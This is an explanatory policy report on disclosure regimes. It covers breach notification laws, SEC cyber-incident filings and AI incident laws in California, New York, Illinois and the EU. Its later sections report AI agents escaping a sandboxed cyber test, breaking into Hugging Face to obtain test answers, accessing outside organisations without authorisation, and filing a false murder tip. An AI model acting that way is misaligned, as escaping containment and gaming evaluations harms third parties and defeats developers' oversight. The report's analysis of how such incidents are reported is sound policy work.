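The researchers reran the model without the finance and business sectors to check whether large national companies had distorted the results. They describe the results as robust because no effect changed direction, but the effect of the risk-of-harm exemption did, going from 21% fewer known breaches to about 2% more, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of publication fell to about 28% and was no longer statistically significant. The exemption may still reduce the number of known breaches, because medical providers made up much of the remaining data and they report under federal rules that a state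 exemption may not affect. But the exemption accounts for 17 percentage points of the estimated increase, and without them the total would be closer to 1,140 than 1,264.

The most useful result may be that publishing breach notices reduces selection bias as well as under-reporting. In states where the attorney general published notices, the typical known breach was small. Where the attorney general kept notices private and companies did not have to tell credit agencies, the median known breach involved 6,000 records. Breaches in those states mostly became public when an affected person told someone, which is more likely when thousands of people are affected.

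### Separating better data from fewer breaches

Legislators wanted these laws to inform people and to reduce breaches and identity theft. The number of reported breaches cannot show whether the laws achieved those reductions. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, explain that a law forces companies to disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the count can rise even if security improves.

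"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" measured identity theft using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. It compared states that had adopted a law with states that had not, for every half-year from 2002 to 2009, controlling for permanent differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The published estimate was that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%.

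Later studies found smaller effects. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, estimated a reduction of 2.5%, give or take three percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found an early fall that did not last. Romanosky and colleagues' estimate had also changed as they added data. Dissent (2010), in *Recommended*, excerpted Romanosky's post describing the first version, and Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported the second.

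| Study | Years of data | Estimated effect on identity theft |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues, first version | 2002–2006 | Small fall, not statistically significant |
| Second version | 2002–2007 | 2% fall |
| Published version | 2002–2009 | 6.1% fall |
| Bisogni and Asghari | 2005–2017 | 2.5% fall, ±3 points |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | Fall in 2005–2010, no significant change overall |

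Romanosky attributed the initial rise in the estimate to more data and to companies and consumers having had more time to respond to the laws. The later decline may have occurred because states with and without a law became more alike, which would reduce the measured effect even if the laws worked. States with a law contained about a third of US companies in 2005 and 84% by 2008. A national company that had set up procedures for California could easily use them everywhere, so people in states without a law were benefiting too.

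Breaches are also only one cause of identity theft. Bisogni and Asghari cite a survey in which breaches accounted for 11% of cases. If the whole 2.5% reduction came from those cases, identity theft caused by breaches would have fallen by about 23%. Counting complaints can also hide some of the laws' benefit, because a letter about a breach can prompt someone to discover and report a theft that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

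The studies of breach numbers are harder to interpret. Bisogni and Asghari found that known breaches rose by 11% after a state passed a law and by 28% when the attorney general published notices, each give or take 12 points. Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant change in the number or size of breaches and call their results "precisely estimated nulls". But under the usual reading of their type of model, their main estimate is a 4% fall in the number of breaches. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall to a 21% rise, so the results are compatible with a law that prevented one breach in five.

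Vaaler and Greenwood also note that 14 states began publishing breach reports during the years they studied, which made breaches there easier to count. Their model corrects for changes that affected every state in the same year, but states began publishing at different times. They consider it unlikely that this added visibility exactly canceled a real fall in breaches, and they report similar results for different kinds of companies and breaches. Still, many cases in their main source came from state governments, so they could not fully separate deterrence from better data.

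Kesari's study of individual provisions, summarized in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, found that a duty to tell state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased those reports by 4%. The second result is a reason to be cautious about abolishing risk-of-harm exemptions, because a rule that produces more complete data may also produce more letters than people will read. The evidence that these laws improve data is stronger than the evidence that they prevent harm. Telang, who co-wrote the 2011 study, has written that "little empirical evidence supports or disputes disclosure laws' effectiveness" (quoted in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, 2024).

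### Lessons for designing a disclosure regime

The clearest lesson is that regulators should publish the reports they receive. Both estimates of the effect of publication, 43% and 28%, measure how many breaches became known to the public, because they use databases that copy entries from attorneys general's websites. They don't show that companies reported more breaches to the regulator. But researchers and customers can't use a report they can't see, and publishing it requires no extra work from the company.

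Publication might also discourage companies from reporting. European companies must report breaches to national authorities, which generally did not publish the notices when Bisogni and Asghari wrote. The Dutch authority received 20,881 reports in 2018, while the Identity Theft Resource Center counted 1,244 breaches in the entire United States. Bisogni and Asghari suggest that companies "over-inform" the authorities because a confidential report does little damage to their reputation. The European rules also carry much larger potential fines, and the American figure includes only breaches that became public, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of confidentiality. As a compromise, Bisogni and colleagues propose that authorities publish notices after a grace period.

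A second lesson is that every state should use the same reporting trigger. The same lost laptop may lead to a published report in one state, a private letter in another and no notice in a third, so combined state figures reflect differences in law as well as in security. Vaaler and Greenwood recommend a federal system in which an expert body would set common standards and publish the data in an accessible form. If a regime keeps a risk-of-harm exemption, it could require companies to send the regulator a brief record of each breach they decided not to disclose. The regulator would then know how often companies used the exemption, even though the public would receive fewer letters.

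Every report should also give the dates of the event, its discovery and the report itself. Companies usually have these dates or can estimate them. Analysts can use them to measure delays in detection separately from delays in disclosure, and to correct recent counts for reports that haven't arrived yet.

The hardest problem is that companies only have to report the breaches they detect, which gives them little reason to look. Retail and other businesses had the lowest rate of known breaches in Bisogni and colleagues' data, one-twelfth of the rate in education. But their notification letters described only 29 accidental disclosures, when 51 were expected. The researchers suspect that these companies were failing to notice such breaches. The sector with the lowest known rate may therefore have had some of the weakest monitoring. To fix this, a disclosure law would have to be combined with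 a duty to monitor, or with audits that look for unreported events.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

After a data breach, a company can usually list the people whose records it exposed, sort them by state and compare the number with a threshold of 500. Even so, the Identity Theft Resource Center had victim counts for only 55% of the breaches in its data for 2014 and 2015. For many AI failures there is nothing comparable to count. The false murder tip in Philadelphia affected a police inbox, and a model that gets out of its test environment may harm nobody. Grok's deepfakes had many victims, but the company that ran the chatbot may not have known who they were. A threshold based on the number of people affected would miss the first two events and be hard to apply to the third.

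Victims also help to enforce breach laws. Companies have to write to them, and any recipient can tell a journalist or a regulator. Victims can learn of a breach even without the company's letter. Bisogni and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of consumers had heard about a breach from another source before the official notice arrived. If an AI agent exceeds its instructions inside a developer's own systems, outsiders may have no way to notice that a report is missing. Regulators would need another way to detect unreported incidents, such as inspections or protection for employees who speak up.

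Breach laws have a relatively factual trigger. Investigators may struggle to establish whether an intruder copied a file, but they agree on what they are looking for. Whether an AI system exceeded its limits depends on what those limits were, and developers often leave some unstated. This gives a company more room to decide that an event was not reportable, as risk-of-harm exemptions already do for breaches.

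AI developers may also have more to hide. A hacked company can present itself as the victim of a crime, but a developer reporting that its model deceived someone is describing a fault in its own product. In the letters from 2014, companies were more than twice as likely to sound reassuring about their own mistakes as about hacking, which suggests that AI developers might also play down faults in their reports.

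AI disclosure laws will be harder to evaluate than breach laws. Researchers could compare 51 breach laws, adopted over 15 years and covering millions of companies, and check the results against complaints of identity theft. Even so, they still disagree about whether the laws prevented any breaches. The state laws on frontier AI cover only a few developers, most of which operate nationwide, and most AI failures have no independent measure of harm.

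## What have securities rules on cyber incidents shown about materiality tests?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose cyberattacks for the benefit of investors, whereas state breach laws are meant to protect the people whose data a company exposed. Since December 2023, a public company has had to report an attack if it judges the attack material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would think it important.

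### How Item 1.05 works

Public companies use Form 8-K to announce major events between their regular reports. In 2023, an SEC rule added Item 1.05 to the form for material cybersecurity incidents. In that item, a company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its actual or likely material impact. If some of this is still unknown, the company must add it later in an amendment.

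A company must report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Suppose a company detects an attack on Monday, March 2, concludes two weeks later that it is material, and files on Friday, March 20. It has met the deadline, provided that the two weeks were not an "unreasonable delay". If it concludes that the attack is immaterial, no deadline applies.

A company can postpone disclosure only if the US Attorney General determines that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company must contact the FBI or another federal agency promptly after deciding that the incident is material, and officials must rule on the request before the four days run out. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five trade groups for banks and securities firms complain that this exception is much narrower than the law-enforcement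 delays in most state breach laws.

Companies can also disclose an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, a catch-all for other events. It has no deadline, and companies don't have to give the details that Item 1.05 requires.

The definition of materiality comes from the courts. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), a law firm's review of the filings, explains that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, or if it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. When the outcome is uncertain, courts consider both the probability of an event and its size, so a 10% chance of a $200 million loss may matter about as much as a guaranteed loss of $20 million. The SEC has not set a percentage or dollar threshold.

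### The same loss at two companies

Suppose an AI system that screens loan applications fails in the same way at two lenders. It wrongly rejects the same number of people at each, and each lender loses $20 million. Suppose also that both lenders treat a loss as material once it reaches 5% of annual revenue.

| | Smaller lender | Larger lender |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $100 billion |
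| Loss from the failure | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Smallest loss it would report | $5 million | $5 billion |

The smaller lender reports the failure and the larger one does not, although the rejected applicants suffered equally. The larger lender could have 200 such failures in a year, at a combined cost of $4 billion, and still not reach its threshold.

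The same problem distorts comparisons over time. If the smaller lender's revenue grows to $10 billion, the same $20 million failure would be only 0.2% of revenue and would not appear in its reports. A fast-growing AI company could therefore appear to become safer because its revenue grew.

The SEC tries to limit this effect by telling companies to consider more than money, including the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputation and customer relationships. These factors might lead the larger lender to report. But harm to outsiders still counts only to the extent that it ends up hurting the company.

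In July 2024, AT&T reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text-message records covering nearly all of its customers, but wrote that it had not determined whether the incident was likely to have a material effect on its finances. SEC staff questioned its use of an item reserved for material incidents. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), another law firm's review, reports that the staff also rejected AT&T's argument that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe. On the staff's reading, a theft affecting nearly every customer belongs under Item 1.05 only if the company expects serious consequences for itself.

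### What companies filed

In the first months of the rule, companies mostly used Item 1.05 for incidents that they did not describe as having a material impact. Greenberg Traurig suggests they feared the SEC would second-guess a decision not to report. On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, director of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to report immaterial incidents, and those they were still assessing, under a different item, such as 8.01. SEC staff then sent 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05. Companies responded quickly, according to Debevoise's counts.

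| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, named a material impact in the first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |
| Item 1.05's share of the total | 74% | 24% |

Companies disclosed about as often after the statement as before it, with a combined rate of about five notices a month compared with 4.5, but they used a different label. The monthly rate of Item 1.05 filings fell by more than 60%, so a researcher who counted only those filings might have concluded that attacks were becoming rarer.

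The statement made Item 1.05 more informative, since most of the companies that used it afterward identified a material impact. But companies moved many other notices to Item 8.01, which has no required content. Greenberg Traurig found that these filings were considerably shorter and generally gave only a high-level overview.

The law firm Debevoise found two companies that first identified a material impact in amendments to their filings, but another firm, Greenberg Traurig, reported that no amendment had ever confirmed one. The wording of the filings may explain part of the difference. For example, one company described a material impact on its business operations but not on its overall financial condition, which a reader could count as a material impact or not.

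Later counts differ even more, partly because some researchers count companies and others count filings. ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026) reports Debevoise's updated figures. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) collected Item 1.05 filings from the SEC's database to study their effect on share prices. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified filings by content rather than item number.

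| Source | Under Item 1.05 | Under other items |
|---|---|---|
| ComplianceHub, to May 2026 | 29 companies | 50 companies, five of which also used Item 1.05 |
| *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, to November 2025 | 54 filings from 36 companies | Not counted |
| *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, since the rule took effect | 48 filings | About two-thirds of all cyber filings, or roughly 96 |

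*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* treats several filings by one company as separate incidents. Some of these filings may be amendments, since Debevoise had found 13 companies with amendments by February 2025. Amendments would not explain why the study found 36 companies and the later tracker only 29. Because counts differ even for a few dozen public filings, a regulator collecting AI incident reports should give each incident an identification number that its amendments also carry.

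The record is better on speed. Companies that used Item 1.05 took a median of 4.5 business days from detecting an incident to disclosing it, and an average of about eight. Organizations that sent breach letters in 2014 took an average of 38 days after discovery. But the Item 1.05 figures cover only companies that decided to file, and leave out the time other companies spent deciding that an attack was immaterial. About 65% of the companies that filed reported a disruption to their operations, which is easier to recognize early than damage to a company's reputation and harder to hide from customers.

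Most companies that begin with a voluntary notice never file under Item 1.05. In a typical example from 2026, the rental company Upbound Group described incidents under Item 8.01 as "not material" and promised to reassess if the facts changed, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the filings. ComplianceHub suggests that the incidents may really have been minor, or that companies may be using their discretion to avoid a finding of materiality. Readers can't tell from the filings alone which explanation is right, because companies don't have to publish their reasons for deciding that an incident was immaterial.

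### The attacks that companies withhold

In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack, but by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light.

The study concludes that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones, the opposite of what a materiality test is meant to achieve. It also estimates that managers disclose when investors already see about a 40% chance that an attack has occurred. If so, companies are most willing to disclose when outsiders are already suspicious, and voluntary reports will overlap heavily with what journalists and customers could have found out themselves.

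The fivefold gap in share-price effects probably overstates the difference in severity. The withheld group contains only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, and outsiders may be more likely to discover a serious attack than a trivial one. Investors may also be punishing the concealment. The research predates Item 1.05, so it can't show whether the new duty changed managers' behavior. Still, the 40% estimate suggests that companies may not disclose AI failures that leave no outside trace.

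The threat of punishment could discourage withholding, but the SEC has rarely acted on it. ComplianceHub reported in 2026 that the agency had not yet brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing. It did penalize false statements about earlier attacks. The bank Flagstar said in January 2021 that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information, although it had learned a day earlier that attackers had taken customers' Social Security numbers and account details. Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case in 2024.

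The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds now looks like weak evidence of the agency's determination, though ComplianceHub cites it as such in predicting that enforcement of Item 1.05 is coming. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024, and Vaquill's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Update* (2026) reports that the case ended in November 2025 with a dismissal that bars the SEC from bringing it again. It also reports that the agency's enforcement results for fiscal 2025 included no new cases over cyber disclosures.

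### Will the rule survive?

Item 1.05 was still in force in September 2026, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), but its future is uncertain. The five trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind it in May 2025 and repeated the request in April 2026. By then, SEC chair Paul Atkins had opened a review of corporate disclosure rules. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he said the goal was to focus on material information and stop compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) had predicted that the SEC would revise Item 1.05 or pay it less attention.

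Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists an SEC proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices," scheduled for October 2026. The description is broad enough to include cyber incidents. The SEC's November 2026 proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), concerns executive pay, and the agency does not appear to have proposed a change to Item 1.05 itself.

Companies moved to Item 8.01 largely because SEC staff told them to. This weakens the argument in SIFMA's letter that the move proves Item 1.05 unnecessary because companies are disclosing incidents without it. According to ComplianceHub, an early voluntary notice also helps a company show that it was not hiding a material incident. That incentive would weaken if the SEC abolished the mandatory Item 1.05. The figures in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* imply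 about 165 filings on cyber incidents before the rule took effect, so some companies would continue to file without it.

The trade groups' objections to early publication are stronger. Attackers have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless the victims paid a ransom, and news of an unresolved attack can attract other criminals. Companies also risk lawsuits over statements they made before they knew the facts. Extortion would be less of a problem for many AI failures, since there may be no attacker, but publishing an unrepaired weakness would be just as risky.

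Banks already make confidential reports under at least ten federal requirements. Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, reports that the groups opposing the SEC rule also want Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threat information. They therefore object mainly to public disclosure on a short deadline, and less to reporting itself.

### Extending the model to AI

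*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities law to make companies disclose AI failures. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI events are material. It would then add an AI item to Form 8-K, modeled on Item 1.05, and require a section in each annual report on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, and which outside models and suppliers it depends on. Standard machine-readable labels would make the annual sections easier to compare.

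Under this proposal, an AI incident is a development from the use of AI that meaningfully affects the business. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. The definition includes commercial problems that safety researchers might ignore. It would exclude the false murder tip in Philadelphia unless the tip meaningfully affected Anthropic's business.

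Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025, to show that current disclosure is inadequate. Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. A language model classified the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text, rating 67% as positive, 18% as negative and 15% as neutral. Five of the largest technology companies (Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet) made only about 56 of the filings, less than 1%.

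These results show that companies use 8-Ks mainly to announce good news about AI. The study did not start from a list of failures and check which ones appeared in the filings, so it doesn't show how many incidents companies left out. The low numbers from the largest companies are consistent with the size effect described above, which is partly why Strauss and colleagues propose the annual section.

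The main advantage of the proposal is that it uses a system that already exists. Public companies have lawyers and procedures for deciding what to disclose, the SEC publishes their filings in a searchable database, and companies can face penalties or lawsuits for misleading investors. Strauss and colleagues also argue that the cyber rule "seems to have worked" and made disclosures much more timely and comparable. The filing times partly support the claim about speed. The claim about comparability is harder to defend because about two-thirds of cyber filings appear outside the item created for them.

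Investor lawsuits can also expose a false account. In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give federal and state regulators a fuller account. A federal court compared the two versions when it allowed key claims in an investors' lawsuit to proceed (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). Mandatory reports to a safety regulator can help investors check what a company tells them, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to keep its accounts consistent.

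The same lawsuit also shows how liability can make disclosures vaguer. The court allowed claims over Cruise's statement that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition, but not over the looser phrase "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the law firm Cooley, therefore advise companies to prefer nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to test against a definition. The advice is legally sensible, but researchers need defined terms to compare incidents.

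Annual disclosures have tended toward boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, and an academic study that found much of this discussion superficial. According to SIFMA's letter, companies also copied one another in the annual cybersecurity section that the SEC introduced alongside Item 1.05, until their descriptions looked alike. The trade groups want to abolish that section and so have an interest in calling it useless, but their account fits the pattern in AI disclosures. An AI section made up of general descriptions would probably become boilerplate too.

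Another limitation is that ongoing disclosure duties apply to public companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote. Until 2012, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress then raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or high-income investors, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder, however many people invest through it. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind these vehicles and requiring registration once a company has, for example, raised $1 billion privately. Public companies that invest in AI developers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, already file 8-Ks, but they would have to report a failure at the developer only if it mattered to shareholders of their own, much larger business.

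Even a developer that goes public may not have to report its most alarming failures. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that jeopardize the company's own information systems or the data in them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been subject to Item 1.05, the damage to Hugging Face would not by itself have required a report. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the event also jeopardized its own systems, and then whether its investors would think it important.

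An AI item like the one Strauss and colleagues propose would remove the question of whose systems were affected, but disclosure would still depend on the effect on the company's business. The SEC is unlikely to adopt such an item soon because, according to SIFMA's letter, Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks. Merken and Scarcella note that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior it discovers during testing if there is no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

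## What do the AI incident laws require, and what did they catch in 2026?

Securities rules protect investors, so they do not always require companies to disclose a dangerous failure that costs shareholders little. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at such failures. When AI agents from several developers broke into the systems of outside organizations in 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's had, but Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no such break-in so far has clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident.

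### Three states, one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
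2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft; or evade the control of its developer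 or user.

The other two states copied this definition but changed the deadline. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

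| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that one occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
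| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First anonymized summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. New York's governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that legislators instead won a 72-hour deadline and a "reasonable belief" trigger. Suppose a developer finds on March 1 that a model has tampered with its monitoring, but concludes only on March 20 that this shows materially increased catastrophic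 risk. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident on March 20 and has until April 4 to report it. In New York, the 72 hours could begin in the first days of March.

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. In California and New York, all frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face a penalty for failing to do so. For a company just above that line, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

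None of the three laws requires a developer to notify organizations harmed by its model. The reports go to state officials, who keep them confidential and later publish anonymized totals. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might first appear in a public summary two years later, as part of a count. The laws also let members of the public file reports, which matters because a victim may notice an incident before the developer does. But state officials must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's reports is optional.

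### Europe's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

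Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident to the national authority where it occurred, as soon as they have established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, lists the maximum time allowed as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and two days for the most serious cases. The European Commission originally gave August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay would make little difference to the 2026 cases, which raise questions about Article 55.

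Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, which depends on harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition is wider than California's in that serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. But it has no equivalent of California's fourth category, so a model that deceives its developer without causing any of these harms has not caused a serious incident. Failing to report can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

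### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters it uses in its public products and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have instructed them to do so.

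Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether these facts met the state definition. The table follows their analysis but splits California's fourth category into its parts.

| Part of the definition | Does the case meet it? |
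|---|---|
| 1. Access to model weights, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| 3. Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| 4a. Deceptive techniques against the developer | Unclear. The agents bypassed restrictions, but may not have tried to hide it |
| 4b. Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Probably, if the agents' methods count as deceptive |
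| 4c. Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | Arguably. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but in a closed environment |
| 4d. Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

The last part is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI make a model more capable of harm, and that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people. A reasonable counterargument is that the law's own definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as dangerous conduct, and these agents did both without being told to. Anyone who had assumed that the models would stay within their limits learned that the risk was higher than they thought. The law doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so it doesn't settle the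 argument.

A test with several uncertain parts also makes it easy for a company to justify not reporting. Suppose its lawyers give each of the three contested parts (4a, 4c and 4d) a 60% chance of applying, independently of the others. The chance that all three apply is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the company could decide that it probably has no duty to report, even though each part on its own probably applies. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated, and the report is meant to get that information to the government.

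*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the case fell below the threshold. That outcome follows from a late change to the bill. According to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, amendments made to satisfy opponents narrowed some categories to events "that actually result in harm". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's broader 2024 bill, SB 1047, and signing this narrower one instead.

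In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. But the law does not exempt unreleased models, and its reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face case did not qualify because it lacked the required harm or proven deception.

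OpenAI's proposal would help with that problem too, but only for a narrow group of events. It defines a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover Hugging Face. It would leave out a model that files false information through an ordinary web form, as Anthropic's did in Philadelphia. (How lawmakers could draw a better threshold is the subject of a later section.)

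### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt it, because the attack caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the case was reportable but that future cases may not be.

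It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about it. If the Act doesn't cover these models, the AI Office may have no right to reports about the most capable models until companies release them.

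The AI Office has acted as though it has authority, judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and sending both companies formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, says the requests concern the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A voluntary or doubtful report can therefore still help a regulator that has the power to ask for more.

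In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. OpenAI gave notice about Hugging Face, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it filed no formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

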